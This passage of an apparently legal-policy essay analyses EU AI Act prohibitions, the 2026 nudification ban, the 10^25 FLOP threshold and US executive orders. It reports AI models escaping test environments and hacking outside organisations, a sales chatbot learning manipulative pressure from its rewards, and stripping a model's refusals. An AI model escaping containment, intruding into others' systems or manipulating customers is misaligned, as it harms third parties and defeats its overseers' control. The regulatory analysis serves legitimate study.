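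The ban on live identification has a similar boundary. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that let the police ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Civil-liberties groups argued that this would violate the AI Act. Whether it would depends partly on whether the police match faces during the march or later from recordings, because point (h) covers only "real-time" systems. The harm to a marcher who is fined may be the same in both cases.

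The ban on social scoring requires an effect, but unfair treatment is enough, even without injury. The guidelines' examples of prohibited scoring include a welfare agency that estimates fraud risk from facts with no apparent relevance, such as a spouse's nationality. The Dutch tax authority's use of dual nationality in its benefits algorithm looks very similar. If a regulator had applied this ban early enough, it wouldn't have needed to predict the debts, family separations and suicides that followed.

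### How the manipulation ban stopped depending on intent

The European Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, prohibited AI that used subliminal techniques "in order to" distort a person's behaviour, so a regulator would have had to show that a company meant to distort behaviour and that the result was harmful or likely to be. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament each changed the clause before they agreed on the final version.

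| Version | Required link to the distortion | Required harm |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Purpose ("in order to") | Physical or psychological harm, caused or likely |
| Council, December 2022 | Objective or effect | Physical or psychological harm, caused or reasonably likely |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Objective or effect | Significant harm, caused or likely |
| Final Act, 2024 | "The objective, or the effect" | Significant harm, caused or reasonably likely |

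Under the 2021 wording, the makers of System A, the predatory sales chatbot, could have said that they wanted higher sales and had no plan to distort their customers' judgement. The customers had also lost money, but a financial loss was neither physical nor psychological harm, though it might have led to both. The final wording removes both defences. States made a similar correction to the law of war in 1977, when they replaced "calculated to cause" with "of a nature to cause" in the rule on unnecessary suffering.

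Parliament also extended the clause beyond subliminal techniques to "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones. "Purposefully" could have made intent relevant again. The guidelines avoid this by accepting that a system may manipulate people without anyone planning it, for example because it learned manipulative techniques from its training data or rewards. A chatbot that developers reward only for completed sales might learn to pressure confused customers. Point (b), on exploiting vulnerability, doesn't contain the word "purposefully", so it would be simpler to apply to System A.

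Although the final text was broader in other respects, the word "significant" excludes minor harm that the Commission's proposal might have covered. The clause also requires the system to materially distort behaviour, so a regulator still has to show that a customer would otherwise have decided differently.

### What counts as significant harm

The guidelines divide harm into physical, psychological, and financial or economic harm. To decide whether harm is significant, an authority should consider its severity, context, cumulative effects, scale, intensity, duration and reversibility, and the vulnerability of the people affected. The authority also needs a plausible causal link between the manipulation and the harm.

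System A clearly meets these criteria because its customers are vulnerable, their losses are severe, and many will never recover the money. By contrast, the guidelines describe a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Its users may feel discomfort and stress as they quit, but this would not normally count as significant harm.

Many cases in between remain uncertain. Suppose a shopping assistant manipulates each of a million customers into overpaying by €50. The total is €50 million, but hardly anyone has suffered badly. Under the guidelines, an authority should consider both scale and severity, but the guidelines don't specify how to weigh them. Robin Coupland tried to avoid this kind of uncertainty in weapons law by proposing numerical limits for superfluous injury, but governments rejected them. The EU set no numerical limits, and its list is closer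 to the questions that the ICRC replaced them with in 1999.

The guidelines were also late, appearing two days after the bans took effect. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that the Commission had approved them but not yet formally adopted them. Even after adoption, courts may disagree with them, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

### Why the EU added the nudification ban

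In late December 2025, the social media platform X began letting users edit pictures with its built-in chatbot, Grok. Users soon created and shared huge numbers of sexualised images of women and girls. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) describes the scandal as a test of existing EU law. Regulators almost immediately opened investigations into X under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, and the EU's data protection law.

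Article 5 was of little use because its bans on manipulation and exploitation concern AI that distorts people's behaviour, and these victims had only appeared in a photograph. The Digital Services Act could apply to X because people were sharing the images there, but it didn't cover a separate app that produced such images without hosting them. Seck and Maier, of the digital rights organisation Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, thought a ban in the AI Act could help close that gap. Michael McNamara, who led Parliament's work on the ban with the Swedish member Arba Kokalari, told Euronews (2026) that there had been "a big lack of legal certainty until now".

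While companies were waiting for the ban to start, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) published *Targeted and Ignored*, an audit that searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 were women, roughly one in six of the Parliament's female members. These links include weak evidence, such as search results for pages that might never have existed. The audit found manipulated sexual images of eight members, all women, still online. Another 22 had pages in their name that linked directly to a nudification app, often beside their biography or portrait.

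Shultz and colleagues complained that existing EU rules apply only after the harm and rely on victims to find and report the images. Supporters of the new ban had the same concern. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) quotes McNamara as saying the EU was now "stopping it at source". A ban on supplying the software can be enforced before any victim discovers an image.

Spain proposed the addition in the Council, as part of a wider law meant to simplify the AI Act. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) records Finland's objection that new prohibitions could delay the whole package and make the rules less predictable for companies. Slovenia supported the aim but warned against duplicating other EU laws. Belgium also supported it, provided it didn't delay the package, while Ireland asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended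 consequences.

Parliament approved the package on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The vote also covered delays to other parts of the Act, so the abstentions are weak evidence of how much support the ban had. Finland had worried that the law would arrive too close to August, when other duties were due to begin. The legislators signed it on 8 July.

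### What the amendment prohibits

The amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, inserts two points into Article 5. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the adopted text.

Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or that person in sexually explicit activities. It applies unless the person has given consent to that particular use that is freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. Point (bb) covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, as a 2011 EU directive defines it. It applies regardless of consent and even if no child is identifiable. The only exception is for cases where national law recognises a right to handle such material, such as a police investigation or a test of whether a system complies with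 the ban.

Read alone, both points would prohibit a great deal of ordinary image software, because almost any capable image generator could produce such material if its developer removed the safeguards. Paragraph 1a therefore narrows them. A provider, meaning whoever develops and supplies a system, breaks the ban only in one of these cases:

- producing the material is the system's intended purpose;
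- producing it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or features, without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent this and to correct misuse.

A deployer, who uses the system professionally, breaks the ban only by using it for the purpose of producing the material. Under paragraph 1b, editing an existing intimate image doesn't count as manipulation for point (ba) if it neither exposes more of the body nor changes the nature of a sexual act. The ban therefore doesn't cover brightening a picture or replacing its background.

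Recital 12, part of the explanatory text before the articles, adds that the ban should not prevent providers from "developing the technical capabilities" to generate or manipulate images. A laboratory may train a model that could undress people in photographs, but it may not supply a system based on that model without adequate safeguards. A capability threshold would do almost the opposite, since the rule would cover the model because of the ability itself. In *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*, Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority told Soares (2026) that the ban "is not a strict prohibition" and concerned the use of systems, "not the technology itself".

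The new points also differ from the bans on manipulation and exploitation because they don't require an authority to prove significant harm. The legislators decided in advance that an intimate image made without consent is harmful. The authority still has to prove one of the conditions in paragraph 1a, but the only facts it has to establish about the image are what the image shows, whether the person is identifiable and whether they consented.

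This precision leaves some humiliating images outside the ban. Seck and Maier pointed out that many of the Grok images showed women in bikinis and would not necessarily fall under the proposals then before the EU. The final text has the same limit, since Recital 12 excludes realistic, partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity. Silvia Semenzin, a researcher on digital violence whom Soares interviewed, gave the example of AI images that show Muslim women without their hijabs. A woman may experience such a picture as a serious violation, but it doesn't meet the law's definition of intimate.

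The Act also leaves a gap for private users, because its definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activities. An office worker who uses an app at home to turn a colleague's photograph into a nude image doesn't violate Article 5, although the company that supplied the app may. Other laws may cover the worker. According to Seck and Maier, an EU directive on violence against women will require all member states, from 2027, to criminalise producing such images and then making them accessible to the public. That requirement would not cover an image that its maker keeps private.

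### The amendment and Protocol IV

Protocol IV, the laser treaty, and the 2026 amendment both try to prevent a specific injury without banning useful technology that could cause it. Protocol IV relies mainly on what the designers intended, while the amendment starts with intent but also looks beyond it.

| Situation | Protocol IV | The 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| The maker intends the harm | Bans use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to blind permanently, even if they have other combat functions | Bans supplying a system whose intended purpose is to produce the material |
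| The maker doesn't intend the harm but can foresee it | No ban; states must take feasible precautions when they use lasers | Bans supplying the system if the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards are inadequate |
| Someone deliberately misuses a lawful product | No ban on the weapon; states must take feasible precautions | Bans the use if a deployer's purpose is to produce the material |
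| The harm is accidental | Exempts blinding that is incidental or collateral to legitimate military use | Doesn't prohibit a deployer's accidental generation of the material |
| A maker develops the technology but doesn't supply or use it | No ban | No ban |
| The law has to define the injury | Seriously disabling, irreversible loss of sight, with acuity below 20/200 | Realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without consent, or child sexual abuse material |

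The AI Act defines "intended purpose" as the use that the provider intends, as shown in instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documents, so it is easier to prove than it sounds. Norinco's leaflet advertising a laser that could injure soldiers' eyes would have been good evidence under such a definition. But a company can change how it describes its product. If a nudification app began to call itself a photo editor, a regulator relying only on its published purpose might have little evidence against it.

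The rule on foreseeable outcomes covers that app. If an inspector's tests show that it repeatedly undresses people and has no effective safeguards, its description in the app store doesn't matter. Protocol IV has no comparable rule. A range-finder can foreseeably blind a soldier, but it is lawful because its designers built it to measure distance.

States would probably have rejected such a rule for lasers. A range-finder needs its beam to work, and the same beam burns the retina, so an effective safeguard might make the device useless. A photo editor can be built to block nude pictures of real people and still do almost everything its customers want. Markéta Gregorová, who worked on the amendment in Parliament, told Soares that most AI providers already had measures in place and would face minimal costs. Foreseeability is therefore a practical basis for a ban when a developer can remove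 the harmful function without losing the useful ones. Foreseeability would be much harder to apply to a model whose chemistry capabilities could help both students and poisoners.

The amendment is also stricter than Protocol IV about deliberate misuse. A commander who turns an anti-drone laser on soldiers' eyes isn't using a weapon that Protocol IV bans. But a company that deliberately uses ordinary image software to make fake nude images of its employees breaks the AI Act's ban, even if the software is lawful and the company had to bypass its safeguards. The software's provider is not automatically responsible.

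### What "reasonable and adequate" requires

Before the law was final, Seck and Maier objected that the proposals lacked detail about which safeguards would be enough, so providers might each interpret the standard in their own favour. They accepted that the ban should apply only to systems without effective safeguards, because no technical measure can fully prevent the generation of intimate images. But they wanted the law to require detailed explanations of how the safeguards work and how effective they should be, so that independent technologists could test the claims.

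Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) of AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation based in Berlin and Zurich, supported the ban in *Addition to the AI Act*, but feared that it could make open-source developers liable for every misuse of their work. They argued that if somebody removes a model's safeguards and builds a nudification app from it, the law should hold that person responsible and not the original developer. They also thought the law should not ban a system whose safeguards users can bypass only with considerable effort.

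Recital 12 of the adopted text partly addresses both concerns. It lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse requests, filtering its output, restricting its use and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of producing the material. Providers must consider misuse they know about or can reasonably foresee, including attempts to bypass the safeguards without significant technical modification. When people report that a safeguard has failed, the provider must take reasonable corrective measures. What is reasonable may depend on how the provider released the system, for example as open source.

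A standard based on the state of the art can become stricter as safeguards improve, without an amendment. But it doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate. If a provider's filters failed for only three in every 10,000 prohibited requests, the system would still produce 300 images from a million such requests. The phrase "sufficiently reduce" doesn't settle whether that rate is acceptable.

Paragraph 1a requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while Recital 12 accepts safeguards that sufficiently reduce its likelihood. In a dispute, a provider would presumably rely on the recital and a victim on paragraph 1a. The victim may have the better argument, because recitals help courts interpret EU law but can't override its binding provisions.

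It is similarly unclear what counts as a "significant technical modification" of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter. If a user can disable a safety filter by deleting one line of code, the modification hardly seems significant, and the provider may be liable. The provider has a much better defence if the user has to retrain the model on thousands of explicit images. Many cases will fall between these two. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models and the gateway sites that direct people to the apps.

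The Commission may answer some of these questions soon. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that it has opened a consultation, running until 8 January 2027, on draft guidelines for the new bans. The bans began on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), so companies had to comply before they had final guidance, as with the original eight bans.

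### Enforcement since February 2025

A company that breaks any of the Article 5 bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is whichever is lower, as Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €700 million, while a small app maker with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000. The lower limit protects start-ups, but it also benefits many of the likely offenders, since Shultz and colleagues found that most of the harm from sexual deepfakes occurs on small sites, often outside the EU. The ban covers foreign developers who offer their systems to people in the EU, but collecting fines from them may be difficult.

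In September 2026, Denmark's digital agency announced that it had finished its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026). It inspected the telemarketing industry, among others. No fines or court rulings under Article 5 appear to have been widely reported by early December 2026, although a small case before a national authority could easily have gone unnoticed.

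This is weak evidence that companies are complying, because few authorities could punish them for much of the period. The bans took effect in February 2025, but the Act's penalty rules applied only from that August, which was also the deadline for member states to appoint enforcement bodies, called market surveillance authorities. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* describes their powers to demand documents, data sets and source code, order corrections and impose penalties. But in April 2026 the page named a contact point for only eight of the 27 member states, and three of those appointments were not final.

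Published counts of the authorities disagree. In June 2026 Soares reported that only eight states had designated one, while artificialintelligenceact.eu rated the situation as clear in nine states, partly clear in twelve and unclear in six. The law firm CMS, however, says in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* that the states did notify the Commission of their authorities. The counts probably differ partly because CMS includes the many existing regulators responsible for particular products or industries. A regulator can also be on a list before it has the legal power to act. Berdaï told Soares that her authority in Luxembourg could not enforce the AI Act until the national parliament passed a law, "even though we are skilled". She named Italy and Denmark among the few countries that already had such laws.

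The problem persisted when the new bans began. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that in late November, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce them. Belgium had chosen its telecommunications regulator for the main role, but its parliament had not approved the necessary law or set a date for the vote.

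Regulators also had other laws they already knew how to use. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined the American company Clearview AI €30.5 million under data protection law for building a facial recognition database from pictures on the internet. Article 5 now names that practice, but a privacy regulator can still act against it without relying on the AI Act. The investigations into X over the Grok images also used older laws, because the AI Act had no suitable ban at the time.

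If Grok produced such images again, the Commission's AI Office might respond instead of national authorities. The 2026 amendment gives the office exclusive responsibility, with some exceptions, for AI systems built into very large online platforms such as X. It also gives the office responsibility for many systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying general-purpose model. A national authority can ask the office to act against one of these systems, and the office should say within four months whether it intends to.

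## The EU AI Act's computing threshold

The AI Act's bans in Article 5 apply to AI systems of any size. Another chapter regulates general-purpose AI models, and its strictest duties apply to models "with systemic risk". The Act defines systemic risk partly by effect, including reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. But the risk must also be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The legal category therefore depends on what a model can do, and training with more than 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that the model belongs in it.

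### Notification, rebuttal and designation

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model's training compute passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Developers allocate chips before a long training run, so the Commission asks them, in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), to estimate the total before the run starts. The Commission can therefore learn about a model months before anyone could test it. The provider reports its estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3×10^25, and explains how it calculated it.

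A provider whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep counting compute, because any further training it does counts toward the model's total. If a provider releases a model trained with 9×10^24 FLOP and then trains it further with 2×10^24, the total rises to 1.1×10^25 and the model exceeds the threshold after its release.

The provider may argue in its notification that the model, "exceptionally", presents no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof and can offer benchmark results or, for an unfinished model, forecasts of those results. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

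Under the guidelines, a provider cannot argue that its safeguards have removed the danger. In the Commission's view, such a model still poses systemic risks, which the safeguards help manage. A provider has a better argument if competitors have overtaken its model, because the Commission doesn't treat "high-impact" as a fixed level of ability. It compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, and considers how far its compute exceeds the threshold. A new model trained with 2×10^25 FLOP, roughly what OpenAI's GPT-4 is thought to have needed, would now be far behind the leaders, so its provider might well succeed. The provider of System B, the harmless model trained with fifty times the threshold, would have almost no chance, because the absence of harm is not evidence of weak capabilities.

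The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It may do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the criteria in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, and the kinds of input and output. The annex also lists benchmark results and reach, and a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

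Designation partly addresses the complaint that a compute threshold misses small but capable models. It wouldn't help much with System A, the predatory sales chatbot, whose danger comes from how its makers treat customers rather than from unusual ability or reach. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

### What classification requires

Classification requires the provider to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure, but it does not ban the model. Under Article 55, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess risks from developing the model and secure its physical infrastructure. An open-source provider also loses its exemption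 from the documentation rules.

The Act uses compute to identify the provider and harm to decide which incidents the provider must report. A reportable "serious incident" is one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The harms to look for before any incident are broader. The examples in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* range from cyberattacks and disasters involving chemical, biological or nuclear materials to manipulation, violations of fundamental rights and people losing control of a model.

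### A late addition with a number to match

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on what it called foundation models. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead. Negotiators settled on two levels of binding duties only in the final talks of December 2023. In the provisional agreement, the new articles had numbers such as 52c because the drafters had inserted them into an already numbered text.

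The Commission explained that 10^25 FLOP would capture the most advanced models then available, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The legislators thus set the threshold just below the leading products of the day, much as the American government did with its export limits on computers, although nobody had shown that models become dangerous at that point.

The European Commission's *Recital 111* page, which gives part of the Act's explanatory text, calls the Act's computing threshold an "initial threshold" that the Commission should adjust as training methods and hardware improve, and supplement with tests of capability. It also says thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and systemic risk. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, claim less, describing compute as a very crude proxy for risk.

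### Counting compute, and who owns a modified model

The Act counts computation from all activities intended to improve a model before release, but leaves many details open. Under the 2025 guidelines, a developer that merges several models must add up the compute used to train all of them. It may leave out the compute for separate models that only assist training, such as one that scores the main model's answers. Compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data doesn't count either, because a developer may be unable to distinguish that data from other material on the internet. Each operation counts the same regardless of its numerical precision.

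When one company modifies another's model, the guidelines treat the modifier as a new provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold for the compute used in the modification is a third of the compute used for the original model. If the modifier doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, it should use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That legal threshold is 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and 10^23 FLOP for others.

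| Original model | Modifier's threshold if it knows the original compute | If it doesn't know and can't estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters (6.3×10^24 FLOP) | 2.1×10^24 | 3.3×10^22 |
| 400 billion parameters (3.6×10^25 FLOP) | 1.2×10^25 | 3.3×10^24 |
| System B (5×10^26 FLOP) | 1.7×10^26 | 3.3×10^24 |

In the last row, oddly, a company that trained System B further with 10^26 FLOP would stay below the indicative line, even though that is ten times the compute at which a newly trained model is presumed risky. If the company didn't know how much compute the original training had taken, it would cross the line at a thirtieth of 10^26 FLOP.

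The Commission defends the relative measure by arguing that the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. It also wanted to avoid burdening ordinary developers. The Commission's *General FAQ* says most fine-tuning won't make anyone a provider, and the guidelines acknowledge that few modifications may currently meet the criterion.

The weakness is that a dangerous modification, such as retraining an open-weight model to stop refusing requests for help with cyberattacks, may need only a tiny fraction of the original compute. The general test, a significant change in systemic risk, could still cover whoever made the modification, but the compute used would fall below the indicative threshold. The threshold would work better for identifying companies that make a model much more capable than for identifying those that make it less safe.

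### More models above the line

By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models that it believed had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Act uses compute as a proxy for capability, but outsiders often have to estimate compute from capability because developers haven't published enough information. In those cases, Epoch AI looked for models whose benchmark scores matched those of models known to have exceeded the threshold, such as the original GPT-4.

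The number has presumably grown a good deal since. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed it by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators using compute must either cope with many models or keep raising the threshold.

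Official figures would be better than these estimates. *Article 52*, as given on the European Commission's page, requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets, but such a list is not easy to find. The article doesn't require the Commission to publish its decisions on rebuttals, so a provider could have rebutted the presumption without the public knowing, and it is unclear whether any has.

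### Pressure to change the figure

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" so that it reflects the state of the art. The Commission can do so by delegated act, a rule it adopts itself but the Parliament or Council can block. This is much faster than amending the law.

*EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief governments in September 2025 and preferred to keep the matter out of its wider package to simplify digital law. When the Commission published that package in November, the technology lobby group CCIA complained that it had missed the chance to raise an "outdated compute threshold", Euronews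 reported. In April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change.

The 2026 amendments then extended the list of prohibited practices in Article 5 but did not change Article 51, so the threshold is still 10^25. The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks the amended passages, and none are in Article 51.

Raising the threshold would fit the Commission's reading of "high-impact capabilities", which changes as the most advanced models improve. But a tenfold rise might not keep the number of covered models small for long. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A rise would also exempt models that were near the frontier in 2023 and are no less capable of harm today. Anyone worried about a particular dangerous skill would want the threshold lowered, because more efficient training lets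 models gain that skill with less compute. The rebuttal procedure partly substitutes for a rise by allowing weaker models to be exempted one at a time, but each provider has to comply with the duties while it makes its case.

### New powers and the first cases

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

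Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that a provider can be fined solely for refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation. These powers may help the EU get access to models faster. The EU had spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June 2026 to share it.

The first serious cases arose from accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 31 July Anthropic announced that its models had hacked three organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). Commission officials said the same day that they were talking to both companies (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

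In October the Commission sent both companies formal requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as an investigation. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson, however, told Bloomberg that it had so far only asked for information and was assessing the replies.

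### What the Commission would have to prove

Compute determines whether the stricter duties apply. Both companies' leading models are almost certainly far above 10^25 FLOP, so neither company is likely to contest the classification. The dispute will probably be about what the models did, what the companies had done to prevent it, and whether the Act covers tests inside a laboratory.

Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers already disagree about the last point. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model is on the market. The exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase refers to deliberate trials outside a laboratory, and an agent that escapes from a laboratory isn't obviously part of such a trial.

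The Commission could reasonably reply that Article 55 requires providers to address risks from the "development" of a model as well as its release, and that the guidelines count the model's lifecycle from the start of its main training run. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The reply would be much stronger if either company had been testing a model already available in the EU, because the exclusion covers only activity before release. Otherwise a court would have to reconcile a duty that covers development with an exclusion that exempts it.

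Even if the Act applies, the Commission would have to show that a company assessed the risk poorly, took inadequate precautions or failed to report a serious incident, because the hacking itself is not the offence. A company that had taken every reasonable precaution might therefore escape a fine even if its model broke into somebody's network, and a company could be fined for skipping its evaluations even if its model had harmed nobody. It is also uncertain whether each break-in was a "serious incident". Destroying valuable data might count as serious harm to property, but reading a few files might not be a serious incident unless it also breached a law such as the EU's data protection rules.

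If a model trained with 5×10^24 FLOP had carried out the same attacks, the victims' losses would have been the same, but the model's provider would have had no duty under Article 55 to assess the risk or report the incident unless the Commission had already designated the model. The Commission could designate the model afterwards, but the duties would apply only from the day it informed the provider.

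## US executive orders from 2023 to 2026

The EU has kept the same compute threshold since 2024, while the US government has changed how it identifies risky models several times, once within ten days. Executive orders make such changes easy because a president can sign or revoke one without a vote in Congress. However, the government can use an order to compel private companies only if an existing statute allows it, so the statute behind an order matters as much as the definition in it.

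### Order 14110 and its interim figures

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It introduced a category called the "dual-use foundation model", which covered a model that met all of these conditions:

- its developer had trained it on broad data, generally without human labelling;
- it had at least tens of billions of parameters;
- people could use it in a wide range of contexts;
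- it performed very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or somebody could easily modify it to do so.

The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in many targets, and evading human control through deception.

The definition required both size and performance, so small models fell outside it however dangerous they were. A model with 8 billion parameters that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen would not have counted. The order gave no test or cut-off for performance. It left the technical conditions for reporting to the Department of Commerce and supplied interim figures. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they had trained it mainly on biological sequences such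 as DNA. Companies also had to report any computing cluster that could theoretically perform more than 10^20 operations per second, if its machines shared a data centre and a fast network.

A cluster at the limit would have needed about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, counting each at 10^15 FLOP/s. Running at 40 percent of full speed, it would have reached the general training threshold of 10^26 operations in 29 days. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, presumably because the drafters thought a specialised model could be dangerous at a much smaller scale. EvolutionaryScale trained the largest version of ESM3, a protein model announced in June 2024, with about 10^24 operations, which was ten times the biological threshold but a hundredth of the general one.

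In practice, the interim figures replaced the definition. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, even a harmless one, but not a dangerous language model trained with 10^25. These errors did limited damage because developers only had to report their training plans, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of their safety tests.

The government compelled these reports under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets it demand information from industry. In January 2024 the White House announced that it had begun using the act for this purpose. The government didn't publish the reports, so outsiders can't tell how many companies filed or what the government learned. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports.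 The bureau estimated that at most 15 companies would exceed the thresholds. It had not finished the rule when Biden left office. By Epoch AI's estimates, the first models trained with more than 10^26 operations, such as xAI's Grok 3, came out in February 2025, when the order was no longer in force.

### Which order revoked it

President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Order 14148, which cancelled dozens of Biden's measures. Many summaries instead credit Order 14179, signed three days later, probably because it is specifically about AI, but that order describes Order 14110 as already revoked. Order 14179 required a review of everything agencies had done under Order 14110, with instructions to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

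In its last week, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which set a stricter compute threshold. The rule would have required a licence to export the weights (the trained parameters) of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies would have had to comply from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

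### Uses the government forbade itself

The Biden administration also produced a rare American list of AI bans based on use. In October 2024 it published a framework alongside a national security memorandum on AI. The framework applied to agencies that use AI in national security systems, and it forbade them to use AI with the intent or purpose of, among other things:

- tracking people solely because they exercised constitutional rights such as free speech;
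- unlawfully disadvantaging people because of their race, sex, religion or disability;
- inferring someone's religion, ethnicity, politics or sexual orientation from biometric data alone;
- inferring someone's emotional state without a lawful and justified reason;
- making the final decision on someone's immigration status;
- removing people from steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

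The list didn't mention training compute or test scores. Its entries on biometric data and emotions closely resembled bans in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, although Article 5 covers companies and excludes national security, while the American list covered only national security agencies. Some entries added little, since a ban on "unlawfully" disadvantaging people forbids what the law already forbade. The entries on immigration and nuclear weapons went further by ruling out particular uses of AI even if no other law did.

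It is unclear whether agencies still have to follow the list. Neither of the January 2025 orders named the memorandum or the framework, so neither directly revoked the list. But Order 14110 had called for the memorandum, which put both documents within the scope of the review. Officials could have suspended or replaced the list without announcing it. This is a weakness of rules that a government imposes only on itself, because outsiders can rarely check what its agencies use AI for.

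The December 2025 executive order on state AI laws did not define AI. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered too burdensome. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House fact sheet from June 2026, describes the order's aim as protecting innovation from an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime". An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the compute thresholds in California's and New York's laws remained in place. The administration was challenging state rules but had not yet offered a federal definition.

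### Order 14409 sorts models and punishes conduct

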